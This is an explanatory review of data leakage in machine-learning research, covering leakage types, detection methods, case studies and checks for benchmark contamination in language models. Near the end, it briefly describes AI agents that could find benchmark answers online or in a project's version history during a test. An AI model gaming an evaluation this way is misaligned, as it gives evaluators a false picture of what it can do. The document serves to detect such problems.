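Kapoor and Narayanan's example of leakage through an illegitimate feature is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Knowing that a patient takes these drugs makes the prediction nearly unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this type of leakage further, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject.

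Whether a feature counts as leakage also depends on what the paper claims. Doctors measure creatinine, a substance in the blood, to diagnose chronic kidney disease. A program that reads laboratory results to save a doctor time can use it, but one meant to predict the disease before anyone has tested for it can't. The usual signs of this kind of leakage are a score far above what experts achieve and one feature that affects the predictions much more than the others.

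### A test set from the wrong population

Temporal leakage occurs when a model is trained on records that are later than the ones it has to predict. If a bank trains a fraud detector on transactions from March and tests it on transactions from January, the detector has been trained on types of fraud that nobody had seen in January. The trace is a random split, or ordinary cross-validation, of dated records.

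Training and test cases can also come from the same people. Researchers who try to detect schizophrenia from EEG recordings usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds. If they split the segments at random, the model can learn to recognise people in the test set whose diagnoses it saw in training. A reader may notice that a paper has many more records than people and doesn't say that each person's records stayed on one side of the split. *MalariaNet*, a paper on detecting malaria in microscope images, describes a public dataset of 27,558 cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers normally split the cells at random, as the paper's first version did.

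The last type is sampling bias, where the test set leaves out part of the population that the claim covers. One study on predicting autism excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. This bias shows up in the exclusion criteria, or in a general claim that rests on data from one hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because it also makes the score too high, though earlier researchers did not.

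### Traces in the text

Reading the paper is the easiest way to check for leakage, but finding no problem in its description of the methods is only weak evidence that there was none. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the errors in the four civil war papers by reading them.

If a paper describes steps applied before the split, that is a reason to look further, although authors don't always describe steps in the order the code ran them. The concern depends on the step. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that rescaling all the data together, a common textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by 0.000 on average across 2,047 datasets. Steps that use the labels or copy cases are more worrying.

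When a dataset has several records per patient, the most common trace of leakage is the lack of any statement about whether the data were split by patient. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of programs that read dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split the data by patient. The review advises editors to treat an unstated split level as a red flag, which is sensible because authors can state it in one sentence.

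Splitting dated records at random inflates test scores only if the patterns change over time. Roth compared random and time-ordered evaluation on 14 datasets with real timestamps. The random split raised the AUC by 0.023 on average and gave a higher AUC on 57% of the datasets. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past patterns shouldn't help predict the future, it made almost no difference (−0.006).

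### Traces in the numbers

A near-perfect score is the best-known sign of leakage, but it can also mean that the task is easy. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) reanalysed a public dataset of 400 patients on which an earlier paper had reported 99.16% accuracy. Yang and Zhao did every preparation step inside the training folds, and their best models still reached about 99%. Scores above 95% for detecting schizophrenia are more suspicious because they are well above the estimated accuracy of ordinary clinical diagnosis.

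A change in sample counts between the data description and the results may come from oversampling or from dropping incomplete records, which is a different problem. When Yang and Zhao deleted every patient with a missing value, 400 patients became 158, and the share with kidney disease fell from 62.5% to 27%. One model then classified all 46 test patients correctly, but those patients no longer represented the population that the dataset described. If a paper doesn't give the class balance of its test set, readers can often calculate it from the scores with the formula for π in the section on consistency tests.

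A dominant feature is strong evidence of leakage, but its absence doesn't rule leakage out. In the kidney data, removing specific gravity, a urine measurement, lowered accuracy the most of any single feature, but only by 2.4 points, which was within the variation between folds. The other tests contained much the same information. Patients with the disease also had more missing values, 3.6 on average compared with 0.7 for the others, and models trained only on which of the 24 fields were blank reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88.

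### Traces on new data

A sharp drop in a model's score on data from elsewhere is the most direct sign that the original score was too high, but it doesn't show why. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia models that did worse at a second hospital because the two hospitals produced images in subtly different ways. Such differences can lower a model's score even if the researchers split their own data perfectly.

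Evidence from independent datasets is also rare. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that only 15.9% had tested their model on one.

### Tests with the code or data

Leakage is much easier to find with access to a project's code and logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors detected flaws such as leakage far more accurately when they had these files than when they had only the finished paper.

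The quickest check for leakage is to search for records that appear in both the training and test sets. A short script finds exact copies, but not resized images, reworded texts or different scans of the same patient. It also misses synthetic records made by SMOTE, a popular oversampling method that blends neighbouring cases into new ones. Roth found that applying SMOTE before the split inflated scores about as much as plain copying. The search can also raise false alarms, since two patients may have identical entries in a dataset with only a few coarse columns.

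A reviewer who suspects that the training and test sets contain records from the same person can split the data by person and retrain the model. Racz and Csukly (2026) did this with a neural network on three public datasets in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*.

| Dataset | People | Five-second segments per person | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by person |
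|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | up to 12 | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | up to 20 | 80.5% | 67.7% |
| RepOD | 28 | up to 144 | 86.3% | 58.1% |

The random split inflated results most in datasets with few people and many segments from each, as would be expected if the model was recognising people. In RepOD, where half the people have schizophrenia, most of the model's apparent skill disappeared when the data were split by person.

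This test needs identifiers, and people who upload public datasets often remove them. Splitting by date also leaves the model with less training data in the early rounds, and it may do worse for that reason alone. Roth controlled for this by comparing the time-ordered result with the result from a random split that used training sets of the same size. Without such a control, a fall in the score can overstate the leakage.

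A reviewer who suspects a feature of leakage can remove it and retrain, but a small change in accuracy doesn't rule leakage out, because other features may carry the same information. In the kidney data, removing creatinine and blood urea, two direct measures of kidney function, changed the accuracy by 0.1 points because other fields could replace them. Removing all the kidney, urine and blood-cell fields together lowered it from 99% to 89%. A large fall isn't proof of leakage either, since removing a legitimate predictor can have the same effect. Someone still has to decide whether the feature would be available in real use.

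Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure for leakage. The reviewer randomly reassigns the labels and reruns everything from the raw data, including the preparation. The shuffled labels have no relationship to the data, so a score clearly above chance must come from leakage. Yang and colleagues' experiment with random numbers works the same way. Guessing on its 50 test cases would give 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so its score of 76% is almost four standard deviations above chance.

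The label-shuffling test catches leakage from feature selection and oversampling that use the shuffled labels. It misses illegitimate features because shuffling breaks their link with the label, as it does for every other feature. It also misses duplicates that were already in the raw data, since the two copies get unrelated labels. It misses multiple records from one person for the same reason, unless the reviewer shuffles by person so that all of that person's records share a label. If the released data contain only the features that were already selected, shuffling can't show how they were selected.

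Static analysis examines code without running it. Yang and colleagues wrote a static analysis program for notebooks, the documents in which many data scientists write and run their code. It follows each dataset through the code and marks operations that copy rows or combine them, such as taking an average. It checks whether anything derived from the test rows reaches the training data, and whether the notebook uses the same test data repeatedly. On 94 manually labeled notebooks, 40 of its 41 warnings were right (a precision of 97.6%), but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. It can't detect illegitimate features or a split that ignores dates or patients, because those depend on what the data mean. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), an extension for a popular code editor, builds on this program and also suggests corrections.

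### How common is leakage?

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 Princeton University's list had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. There seems to be no later count, and Roth still used the figure of 648 in 2026.

The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because it depends on who has looked for it. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648 papers. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate. They suspect that medicine dominates the list because its researchers put more effort into reviewing each other's work.

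Twenty of the listed reviews give the number of papers they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%), with the share in individual reviews ranging from 15% to 100%. The rate for machine learning papers in general is probably lower, because researchers tend to review fields where they already suspect a problem, and the list leaves out reviews that found none.

Later results also vary a lot. Racz and Csukly found leakage in about 65% of 95 papers on schizophrenia and EEG, and *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found it in 57% of papers on language models in computer security. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as low risk. It judged the studies by their reported methods, so it may have missed errors in the code, but its result is still a good reason not to assume that every medical paper has leakage.

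Young and colleagues report that the share of Alzheimer's studies with a high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The recent figure is encouraging, but the earlier one represents only two of three studies, so there is too little data to show a trend.

Yang and colleagues' program flagged 29.6% of about 108,000 public notebooks for leakage. Many of the flagged leaks probably had little effect on the score, because rescaling was among the most common causes.

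### How much does it inflate scores?

The cleanest estimates come from experiments that introduce one mistake and change nothing else. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested five mistakes this way on eight datasets, and Roth tested a longer list on up to 2,047 datasets. The table gives the average increase in AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data together | −0.01 | 0.0 |
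| Filling in missing values from all the data | −0.11 | |
| Selecting features on all the data | 1.9 | 0.1; 1.8 with many features per case |
| Target encoding on all the data | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Putting copies of test cases in the training set | 1.5 (20% copied) | 1.3 to 2.6 for flexible models (10% copied) |
| Choosing among ten models by test score | | 4.0 |
| Oversampling before the split | | 24.7 with 50 cases; 6.9 with 2,000 |

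Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome in that category. If a postcode has only two patients, each patient's own outcome makes up half of that average. Sharma tested this with made-up categories unrelated to the outcome. The AUC rose by 5.9 points with about two cases per category, but by only 0.6 points with 50.

Averages like these hide large differences between datasets. Target encoding added 9.8 points on one of Sharma's datasets and nothing on another, where the leak-free AUC was already 0.997. Five of the eight datasets had a leak-free AUC above 0.95, so there was little room for inflation. Leakage can inflate scores much more on harder tasks. *Chasing Shadows* added 20% of the test set to the training data of language models that look for security flaws in code, and their F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

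The 4.0-point gain Roth reports from choosing among ten models is partly a real improvement, because the comparison was with a model picked at random. On datasets with 100,000 cases, where luck hardly matters, the chosen model was still 3.5 points better. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size of roughly 1,900 cases.

### Why comparisons between studies mislead

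Two studies seem to disagree about how much leakage matters. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) reviewed 19 studies and scored each for leakage, mainly by whether it used features that define the disease or closely follow it. The 14 studies with high leakage averaged 95.48% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the other five. *Uncovering Data Leakage in Imbalanced Datasets with Popular Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a master's thesis from Charles University, tested the effects of several common mistakes on more than 30 datasets. Oversampling severely distorted the scores, but the other mistakes had marginal or negligible effects on average, with some exceptions.

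The kidney review and the thesis disagree partly because they measured different things. The review is mostly about illegitimate features, while the thesis is about mistakes in the modelling process, so both could be right. But the thesis gives a much more trustworthy estimate of how much leakage adds to a score, because it compares the same data with and without the mistake. Roth's experiments, on far more datasets, also found that oversampling did the most damage.

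The kidney review compares different studies on different patients. Eight of its 14 high-leakage studies used the public dataset of 400 patients that Yang and Zhao reanalysed, and none of the five low-leakage studies did. Yang and Zhao found this dataset easy to classify. Even without the kidney, urine and blood-cell fields, their model got 89% right, well above the low-leakage group's average of 80.2%. Some of the 15-point gap between the groups therefore probably comes from differences between the patients. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but a significance test can't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of the dataset when the two occur together. One of the five low-leakage studies also had some leakage, because it used a urine test that is part of the definition of the disease. It stayed under the threshold because it had no other fault.

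Hossain and colleagues also ran a controlled test, which found a much smaller effect. Adding the features that define the disease raised the accuracy of four models by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 patients, so the gains would amount to one to six more patients classified correctly.

Other differences between studies can distort the gap in either direction. Groups that avoid leakage may also choose harder tasks or larger, messier datasets, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to leakage. They may also build better models, which would hide some of the inflation.

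Comparing different studies can still give about the right average inflation. In the schizophrenia papers, the median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without, a gap of 11 points. Six of the papers tried both kinds of split on the same data, and their average accuracy was 99.0% with leakage and 88.1% without, also a gap of about 11 points. But in Racz and Csukly's own experiments, random splits inflated accuracy by anywhere from 4 to 33 points, depending on the dataset and the model. Subtracting 11 points from a particular paper's score would therefore correct it poorly, and the only reliable correction is to split that paper's data by person and rerun the model.

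## How were the best documented cases of leakage found?

Controlled experiments measure how much a mistake inflates a score, but they don't show how people find such mistakes in published papers. In the four cases below, investigators traced high scores to a step in the data or the code. For one paper on preterm birth, the printed numbers were enough to find the mistake.

### Preterm birth

An electrohysterogram records the electrical activity of the womb through electrodes on the abdomen, and doctors hope to use it to predict early birth. The best-known public dataset has 300 recordings, 38 of them from women who gave birth early. Several groups reported almost perfect predictions on it in cross-validation, which was surprising for a hard medical problem with so few early births to learn from.

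In *Overly optimistic prediction results on imbalanced data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the methods of 11 of these papers and could not replicate the reported scores with a proper evaluation. They concluded that the most likely cause was oversampling the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

Rebuilding 11 methods from their descriptions is slow, and it leaves some doubt because a rebuilt method may differ from the original. Fazekas and Kovács later tested one of the 11 papers by arithmetic alone. Kovács had co-written the reimplementation study, so the two checks are not fully independent. The paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. It stated that oversampling had raised the number of positives to 244, but not whether the extra cases were used only for training.

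The authors didn't mention stratification either, so Fazekas and Kovács listed all 918 ways to divide 38 positives and 262 negatives into five folds. Their consistency test found that no set of right and wrong answers could produce the reported scores for any of them.

For this paper, a reader can get the same result with a calculator. Five folds of 300 recordings have 60 each, so the average accuracy is the number of right answers divided by 300. An accuracy of 0.9447 would need 283.4 right answers, since 283 gives 0.9433 and 284 gives 0.9467. This is the GRIM test again, with its usual exception that averaging over repeated runs allows more values. Ten repeats of the cross-validation could give 0.9447, from 2,834 right answers out of 3,000.

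The formula for the share of positives closes most of that loophole, because repeating the cross-validation doesn't change the class balance:

π = (0.9733 − 0.9447) / (0.9733 − 0.9139) = 48%.

Only 13% of the real recordings are positive. Allowing for rounding, the three scores and 262 negatives imply between 242 and 244 positives, which agrees with the 244 the authors mentioned. The scores fit, for example, a model that found 223 of 244 positives and classified 255 of 262 negatives correctly, which gives a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 478/506, or 0.9447. Spreading these counts evenly over five folds and averaging gives the same three scores.

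Fazekas and Kovács give a less convincing example of a fit. Their program stopped at the 962nd of about 2.6 million possible fold arrangements, in which one fold has a single positive case and another has a single negative. That arrangement gives an average sensitivity of 0.91382 and an average specificity of 0.97323, which match the printed scores only if the original authors always rounded up. The evenly balanced counts match without that assumption.

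So the scores can't come from five-fold cross-validation on the 300 real recordings. They don't strictly prove that the authors tested on synthetic cases, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the 244 positive test cases the authors reported. If the authors did test on synthetic cases, 206 of the 244 were synthetic.

A careful reader of this paper could therefore have noticed the problem from a clue in the text and confirmed it using the scores. The same calculation may not work for all of the other ten papers, because sensitivity and specificity are too close together when scores are near perfect.

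### Civil war

In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil wars with an AUC of 0.94. Three older logistic regression models scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on the same test. Papers by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) also reported large advantages for complex models. All four papers appeared in leading political science journals.

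Although the size of the advantage was suspicious, Kapoor and Narayanan started with a literature search, not with these four papers. They found 124 papers, of which 15 predicted civil war and used a train-test split. Twelve of those had complete public code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read the 12 papers and their code, and reran the analysis wherever they found an error. The four papers with errors were the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. If four of the 12 had contained errors at random, the chance of it being those four would have been 1 in 495, though a reviewer may also look harder at papers with surprising claims.

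Three of the four errors had the same origin. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the missing values of the training and test data together and released the resulting dataset, which Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, then reused. The table gives the reported and corrected AUCs for the best model of each kind.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
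|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake by including proxies for the outcome, civil war, among their features, which gave their models near-perfect accuracy. After correction, their complex models were no better than logistic regression.

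Complex models kept an advantage over logistic regression only in Wang's paper, where it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Even that advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan used a separate test set instead of cross-validation. The best logistic regression model then scored 0.80 and the best complex model 0.77.

#### How filling in blanks gave away the answers

Filling in missing values from all the data made almost no difference in Sharma's experiments, but it did great damage here because of the function that Muchlinski and colleagues used. That function estimates each missing value from similar rows, and it judges similarity partly by the outcome (war or peace). A country at war therefore got values typical of countries at war, and the model could infer the war from those values.

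The study's preprint, from Princeton University, traces the leak in agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the feature that mattered most to the random forest. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped a lot. Among the filled-in values they did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in that range mean peace. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so it can only learn that higher values mean more risk, or less, which is why the leak helped the complex models more.

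The amount of missing data made the leak worse. In the separate test set that Muchlinski and colleagues used, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features were blank in every row. The published article didn't mention this. Kapoor and Narayanan ran a simulation with 2,000 invented cases and one feature, deleted up to 95% of its values and filled them in with the same function. The random forest's accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data should make prediction harder. Colaresi and Mahmood's data had only 17% of its values missing, but their model's AUC still fell by 0.16 after correction.

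The corrected figures are not good estimates of how predictable civil wars are, but they are more reliable for comparing the models. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a test set missing 95% of its values is a poor one however the gaps are filled. For the other two papers in the table, they filled in the training and test data separately but used the same function, which requires the outcome of every row, so those corrected scores may still be slightly too high.

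#### What the critics missed

Two critiques of the 2016 paper appeared in the same journal in 2019, but neither identified the problem with the missing values. Wang's critique corrected a different issue and reused the filled-in data. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to both critiques with clarifications and new code, but the new code still contained the error. Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman later commented on drafts of Kapoor and Narayanan's reanalysis.

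The preprint claimed that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, but the main text of the 2023 journal article omits this claim. The claim seems right for the three papers that share a dataset, since the missing values were not in the text and specialists who studied the first paper closely overlooked them. A reader could still have questioned the large gap between the models, or the near-perfect accuracy in the fourth paper, without knowing the cause.

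Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, such as why each feature is legitimate and how they kept the test data separate. They tried it on the four papers and found that it would have exposed every error, but this was a favourable test because they already knew the errors. They accept that authors can fill in the sheet wrongly, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

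### Cancer microbes

In 2020 Poore, Kopylova and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* in *Nature*. They searched for bacteria and viruses in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic sequences, most of them human, from patients with 33 types of cancer. Models trained on the microbe counts could tell cancer types apart with very high accuracy, which raised hopes for a blood test.

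Some of the microbes looked odd. For example, one of the most informative features for a rare adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. There is no obvious reason for such a virus to be in a human tumour.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data from an earlier cancer microbiome study and found two basic errors. One was that the original team had counted millions of human sequences as bacterial, partly because some of the bacterial genomes in their reference database contained stretches of human DNA.

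The other error created the leak. Sequencing centres handle samples differently, so the original team had transformed the raw counts to remove these differences. The transformation gave each cancer type its own artificial signature, even for microbes that nobody had detected. For example, if no sample contains a sequence from a certain virus, every raw count for that virus is zero. If the transformation turns those zeros into 3.1 for adrenal cancer and 2.6 for all other cancers, a model can identify adrenal cancer perfectly from that virus alone. Splitting the samples into training and test sets afterwards doesn't prevent the leak, because the test samples already contain the same signature.

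This case has no corrected accuracy to compare with the original. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were entirely wrong and that the errors had probably also invalidated more than a dozen later studies that used the same processed data.

The original authors disagreed. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), Sepich-Poore and colleagues compared raw and transformed counts within single batches of samples and found that they predicted cancer type equally well. They also cleaned the reference database, removed human sequences more thoroughly, and still found differences between cancer types. But *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, after outside experts had reviewed the criticisms and the reply. The retraction means that the published findings no longer have adequate support, but it doesn't rule out that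 some tumours have characteristic microbes, which would need separate evidence.

A careful reader who knew some microbiology could have questioned the shrimp virus, but finding the cause required comparing the raw counts with the transformed ones. Training a model only on microbes with almost no raw sequences would have been a quick test, since it should do no better than chance.

### Drug-discovery datasets

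Researchers who predict the properties of possible drugs compare their models on a few standard public datasets, and websites rank the models by score. A high rank is supposed to mean that a model can predict the properties of new molecules well. One reason to doubt this was that some models had scored higher than the measurement noise in the data should allow.

The audit that Chemistry World reported on is *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, by Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026). They wrote a program that checks a dataset's training and test parts for molecules that appear in both, near-copies, and identical molecules with contradictory labels. They ran it on 51 benchmark configurations, some of which share the same data. For example, four of them are the same BindingDB data split in four ways.

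Almost every collection had some molecules in both the training and test parts, but usually not many. Schuh and colleagues give a breakdown of the test molecules in 28 of the datasets:

| Test molecules | Share |
|---|---|
| No problem found | 59.2% |
| Same core structure as a training molecule | 31.5% |
| Very similar to a training molecule | 7.1% |
| Identical to a training molecule | 1.3% |
| Duplicate or contradictory labels | 0.9% |

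Only the last two rows show clear errors. Chemists often want predictions for close relatives of known molecules, so the second and third rows are legitimate test cases, though they are weak evidence of how a model would do on unfamiliar chemistry. Similarly, datasets that pair drugs with proteins often have the same drug in both parts, but usually with a different protein. Exact drug–protein pairs recurred in at most 0.17% of cases.

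Schuh and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by keeping every model's predictions fixed and changing which test molecules counted towards the score. The original winner still came first in 23 of the 28 datasets when they used only the molecules with no problems. The rankings were less stable when they added more molecules with contradictory labels, which was possible in 14 datasets. In 12 of those, the original winner came first less than half the time. But random selections of the same size also changed the rankings, so part of the instability comes from small test sets.

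The news report's claim that rankings changed is therefore correct, but it is easy to overstate because cleaning the test data changed the winner in about one dataset in six. The audit is stronger evidence that small differences between the top models mean little than that those models are bad.

#### Leaks in the models' own code

A model can also have leakage when its dataset doesn't. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined the top three models on each of the 22 drug-property rankings of Therapeutics Data Commons, one of the collections in the other audit. Removing repeats left ten models. Three passed all the checks, four failed because their code was missing or wouldn't run, and three had leakage.

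Two of those three, GradientBoost and XGBoost, came from the same developer. One faulty line of code randomly re-split the whole dataset before the program chose the models' settings, so some of the official test molecules ended up in the data used to choose them. Koleiev and colleagues corrected the line and reran both models. GradientBoost fell from first to third on one ranking, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth on another.

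The third, MiniMol, ranked first on seven lists. Its developers first trained it on about six million molecules and said they had removed all the test molecules from that collection, but didn't explain how. Koleiev and colleagues repeated the removal by matching the text codes that chemists use to represent molecules. This missed some test molecules because the same substance can have more than one code. The drug danazol, for example, stayed in the training collection because its entry there didn't specify the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms.

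The MiniMol leak is probably less serious than training on the test answers themselves, since the training collection held other measurements of these molecules. Koleiev and colleagues excluded the model at this stage, so nobody knows how much the leak raised its scores.

They also deliberately tuned their own models on the public test answers to see how much that would help. These versions reached the top three on ten of the 22 rankings, compared with two for the honestly developed versions. But some of the gains they highlight are overstated. For predicting whether a drug enters the brain, they describe a rise from eighth place to first, but eighth was the rank of their untuned model. With honest tuning it came second, so using the test answers gained one place.

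Most of the audit's authors work at Receptor.AI, which develops competing models. That is a reason to check their findings but not to dismiss them. They chose to act as ordinary users and didn't ask the audited models' developers for help, so the audit doesn't include the developers' side.

CaliciBoost, one of the models that passed the audit, still has results that are hard to explain. It predicts how easily molecules pass through intestinal cells, with a mean absolute error of 0.256 as published and 0.271 when Koleiev and colleagues reran it. Both results are better than the performance limit that Crusius and colleagues estimated for this dataset, so passing the audit doesn't settle the earlier doubts about the noise estimate and the choice of model.

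#### When a whole benchmark fails

Two other audits in this area reached harsher conclusions. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) argues that leakage undermines nearly all published results on a popular test of whether models can find new active molecules. Even models not trained on the benchmark benefited, because the known molecules they started from closely resembled some of the test answers. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* covers a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectrometry, which weighs their fragments. It reports evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 papers that used the benchmark in its first year, including leakage, reliance on shortcuts in the data, and bugs in the scoring code. The auditors found these problems partly by replicating code, and they released a corrected version of the benchmark.

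Someone who read only the papers about these models would have caught little of the leakage. MiniMol's developers did not report how they removed the test molecules, though a reviewer could have asked them. The faulty line in GradientBoost was visible only in the code. The duplicate molecules were in public files, and anyone could have searched for them without reading the papers.

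## How can a language model's benchmark score be checked?

The search for duplicate molecules in the drug-discovery datasets worked because the training and test data were both public. Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data, which can contain trillions of words, so outsiders can't search it for the test questions or retrain the model on a cleaner split. Most benchmarks are on the public internet, often with the answers, and developers collect much of their training data there.

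A reviewer can usually rerun the test, but often only through a paid service that hides some of the settings. The model behind the service may also change without notice. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) mentions a collection of 63 commercial AI services, more than 60% of which changed substantially in performance over time. A rerun that gives a lower score may therefore have tested a different model from the one in the paper. The checks on granularity and ceilings still work, because they need only the printed score and the test.

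### Signs of contamination

Contamination is leakage in which a language model's training data contains the test questions or their answers. Its effect can be large. Leech and colleagues cite a measurement in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra rose from 74.4% to 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, after a single exposure to the test.

The most direct check is to search the training text for the test questions. The checker cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks for any of them in the training data. If those data are secret, only the developer can do this, and readers have to trust the result. A match isn't always a problem, since a reading question may quote an encyclopedia article that the model could legitimately have read. It matters more if the answer is there too. The search misses reworded or translated questions. It also misses what Leech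 and colleagues call contamination laundering, where a model learns from text written by another model that had trained on the test.

Another method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Text that appeared often in the model's training data should get unusually high probabilities, but so does plainly worded text, so the checker needs a comparison. Suppose the suspect model gives the words of the test questions an average probability of 0.5 and those of newly written questions 0.3, while an older model, trained before the test came out, gives both 0.3. Style alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, which suggests that the suspect model was trained on the test questions. The method can fail if a question appeared only once or twice in the training data, and many services don't reveal the probabilities.

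The order of a benchmark's questions can be used to test whether a model trained on the benchmark. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The checker calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 999 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, that order should have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. If the questions are sorted by subject, neighbouring questions resemble each other, and even a model that never saw the file may assign the published order a higher probability. The test also misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time, on scattered web pages.

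A simpler check for memorisation needs only the model's answers. The checker shuffles the options of a multiple-choice test, so a model that has memorised "C" for a question will get it wrong if the right option has moved. Shuffling does not detect a model that remembers the wording of the right option. Some models also favour certain positions, so a fair test compares the change in score with the change caused by shuffling the options of new questions.

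Checkers can also ask a model to reproduce benchmark tasks from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes doing this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a real bug in open-source software. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model each task, the human-written fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out what three other models had memorized, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three reproduced details of some tasks.

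OpenAI's published examples vary in how convincing they are. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier (the project's name and a number) and gave the new code with the right line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it remembered the fix. GPT-5.2 received a hint that nearly revealed the fix, though the model's answer also included a condition about passwords that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this answer the exact fix, but the model put the new lines in a different place, where they would block some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but that comment is in the older code, which any model receives when it attempts the task, and the fix deletes it. Quoting it therefore doesn't show that Claude had seen the solution.

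If a model can't recite a test, that is only weak evidence that it never saw the test. Developers can train models not to repeat text, and a model may benefit from having seen a solution even if it can't quote it.

The last method compares scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same kind. Leech and colleagues report that scores generally drop substantially on new versions of existing benchmarks. The new questions may simply be harder, though, and a second model can help show whether they are. If the suspect model scores 88% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while a model that predates the old test scores 60% and 58%, greater difficulty probably accounts for about two of the ten points. This correction is rough, because harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same amount. Once the new questions are published, models may also be trained on them.

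Slightly altering the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong, along with three altered versions of each. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Scores on original and altered questions can also differ without contamination. Neither set was public, but for the 12 best models, the share of questions answered correctly in all four attempts differed by up to 4.5 points between the originals and the altered versions.

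### Other ways to inflate a score

Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices, ten of which involve contamination. The rest include cherrypicking, misreporting and practices that stop other people from checking a result, such as hiding the settings. They mark many of the practices as plausibly accidental and don't estimate how common any of them is. The list is useful for deciding what to ask authors, but it does not show whether a particular score is inflated.

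A model may have access to the answers during the test even if it never trained on them. They can be in the worked examples in the prompt or in a database that the model searches. An AI agent with internet access may find the benchmark, and a coding agent asked to fix a bug may find the later fix in the project's version history. Reading the transcripts of successful attempts or rerunning the test offline can reveal this.

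Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This sample gives a fairer estimate of the error rate than the audit by Ansari and colleagues, which covered only questions that a model had missed, at least for text questions that require several steps of reasoning. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score about 84% against these reference answers.

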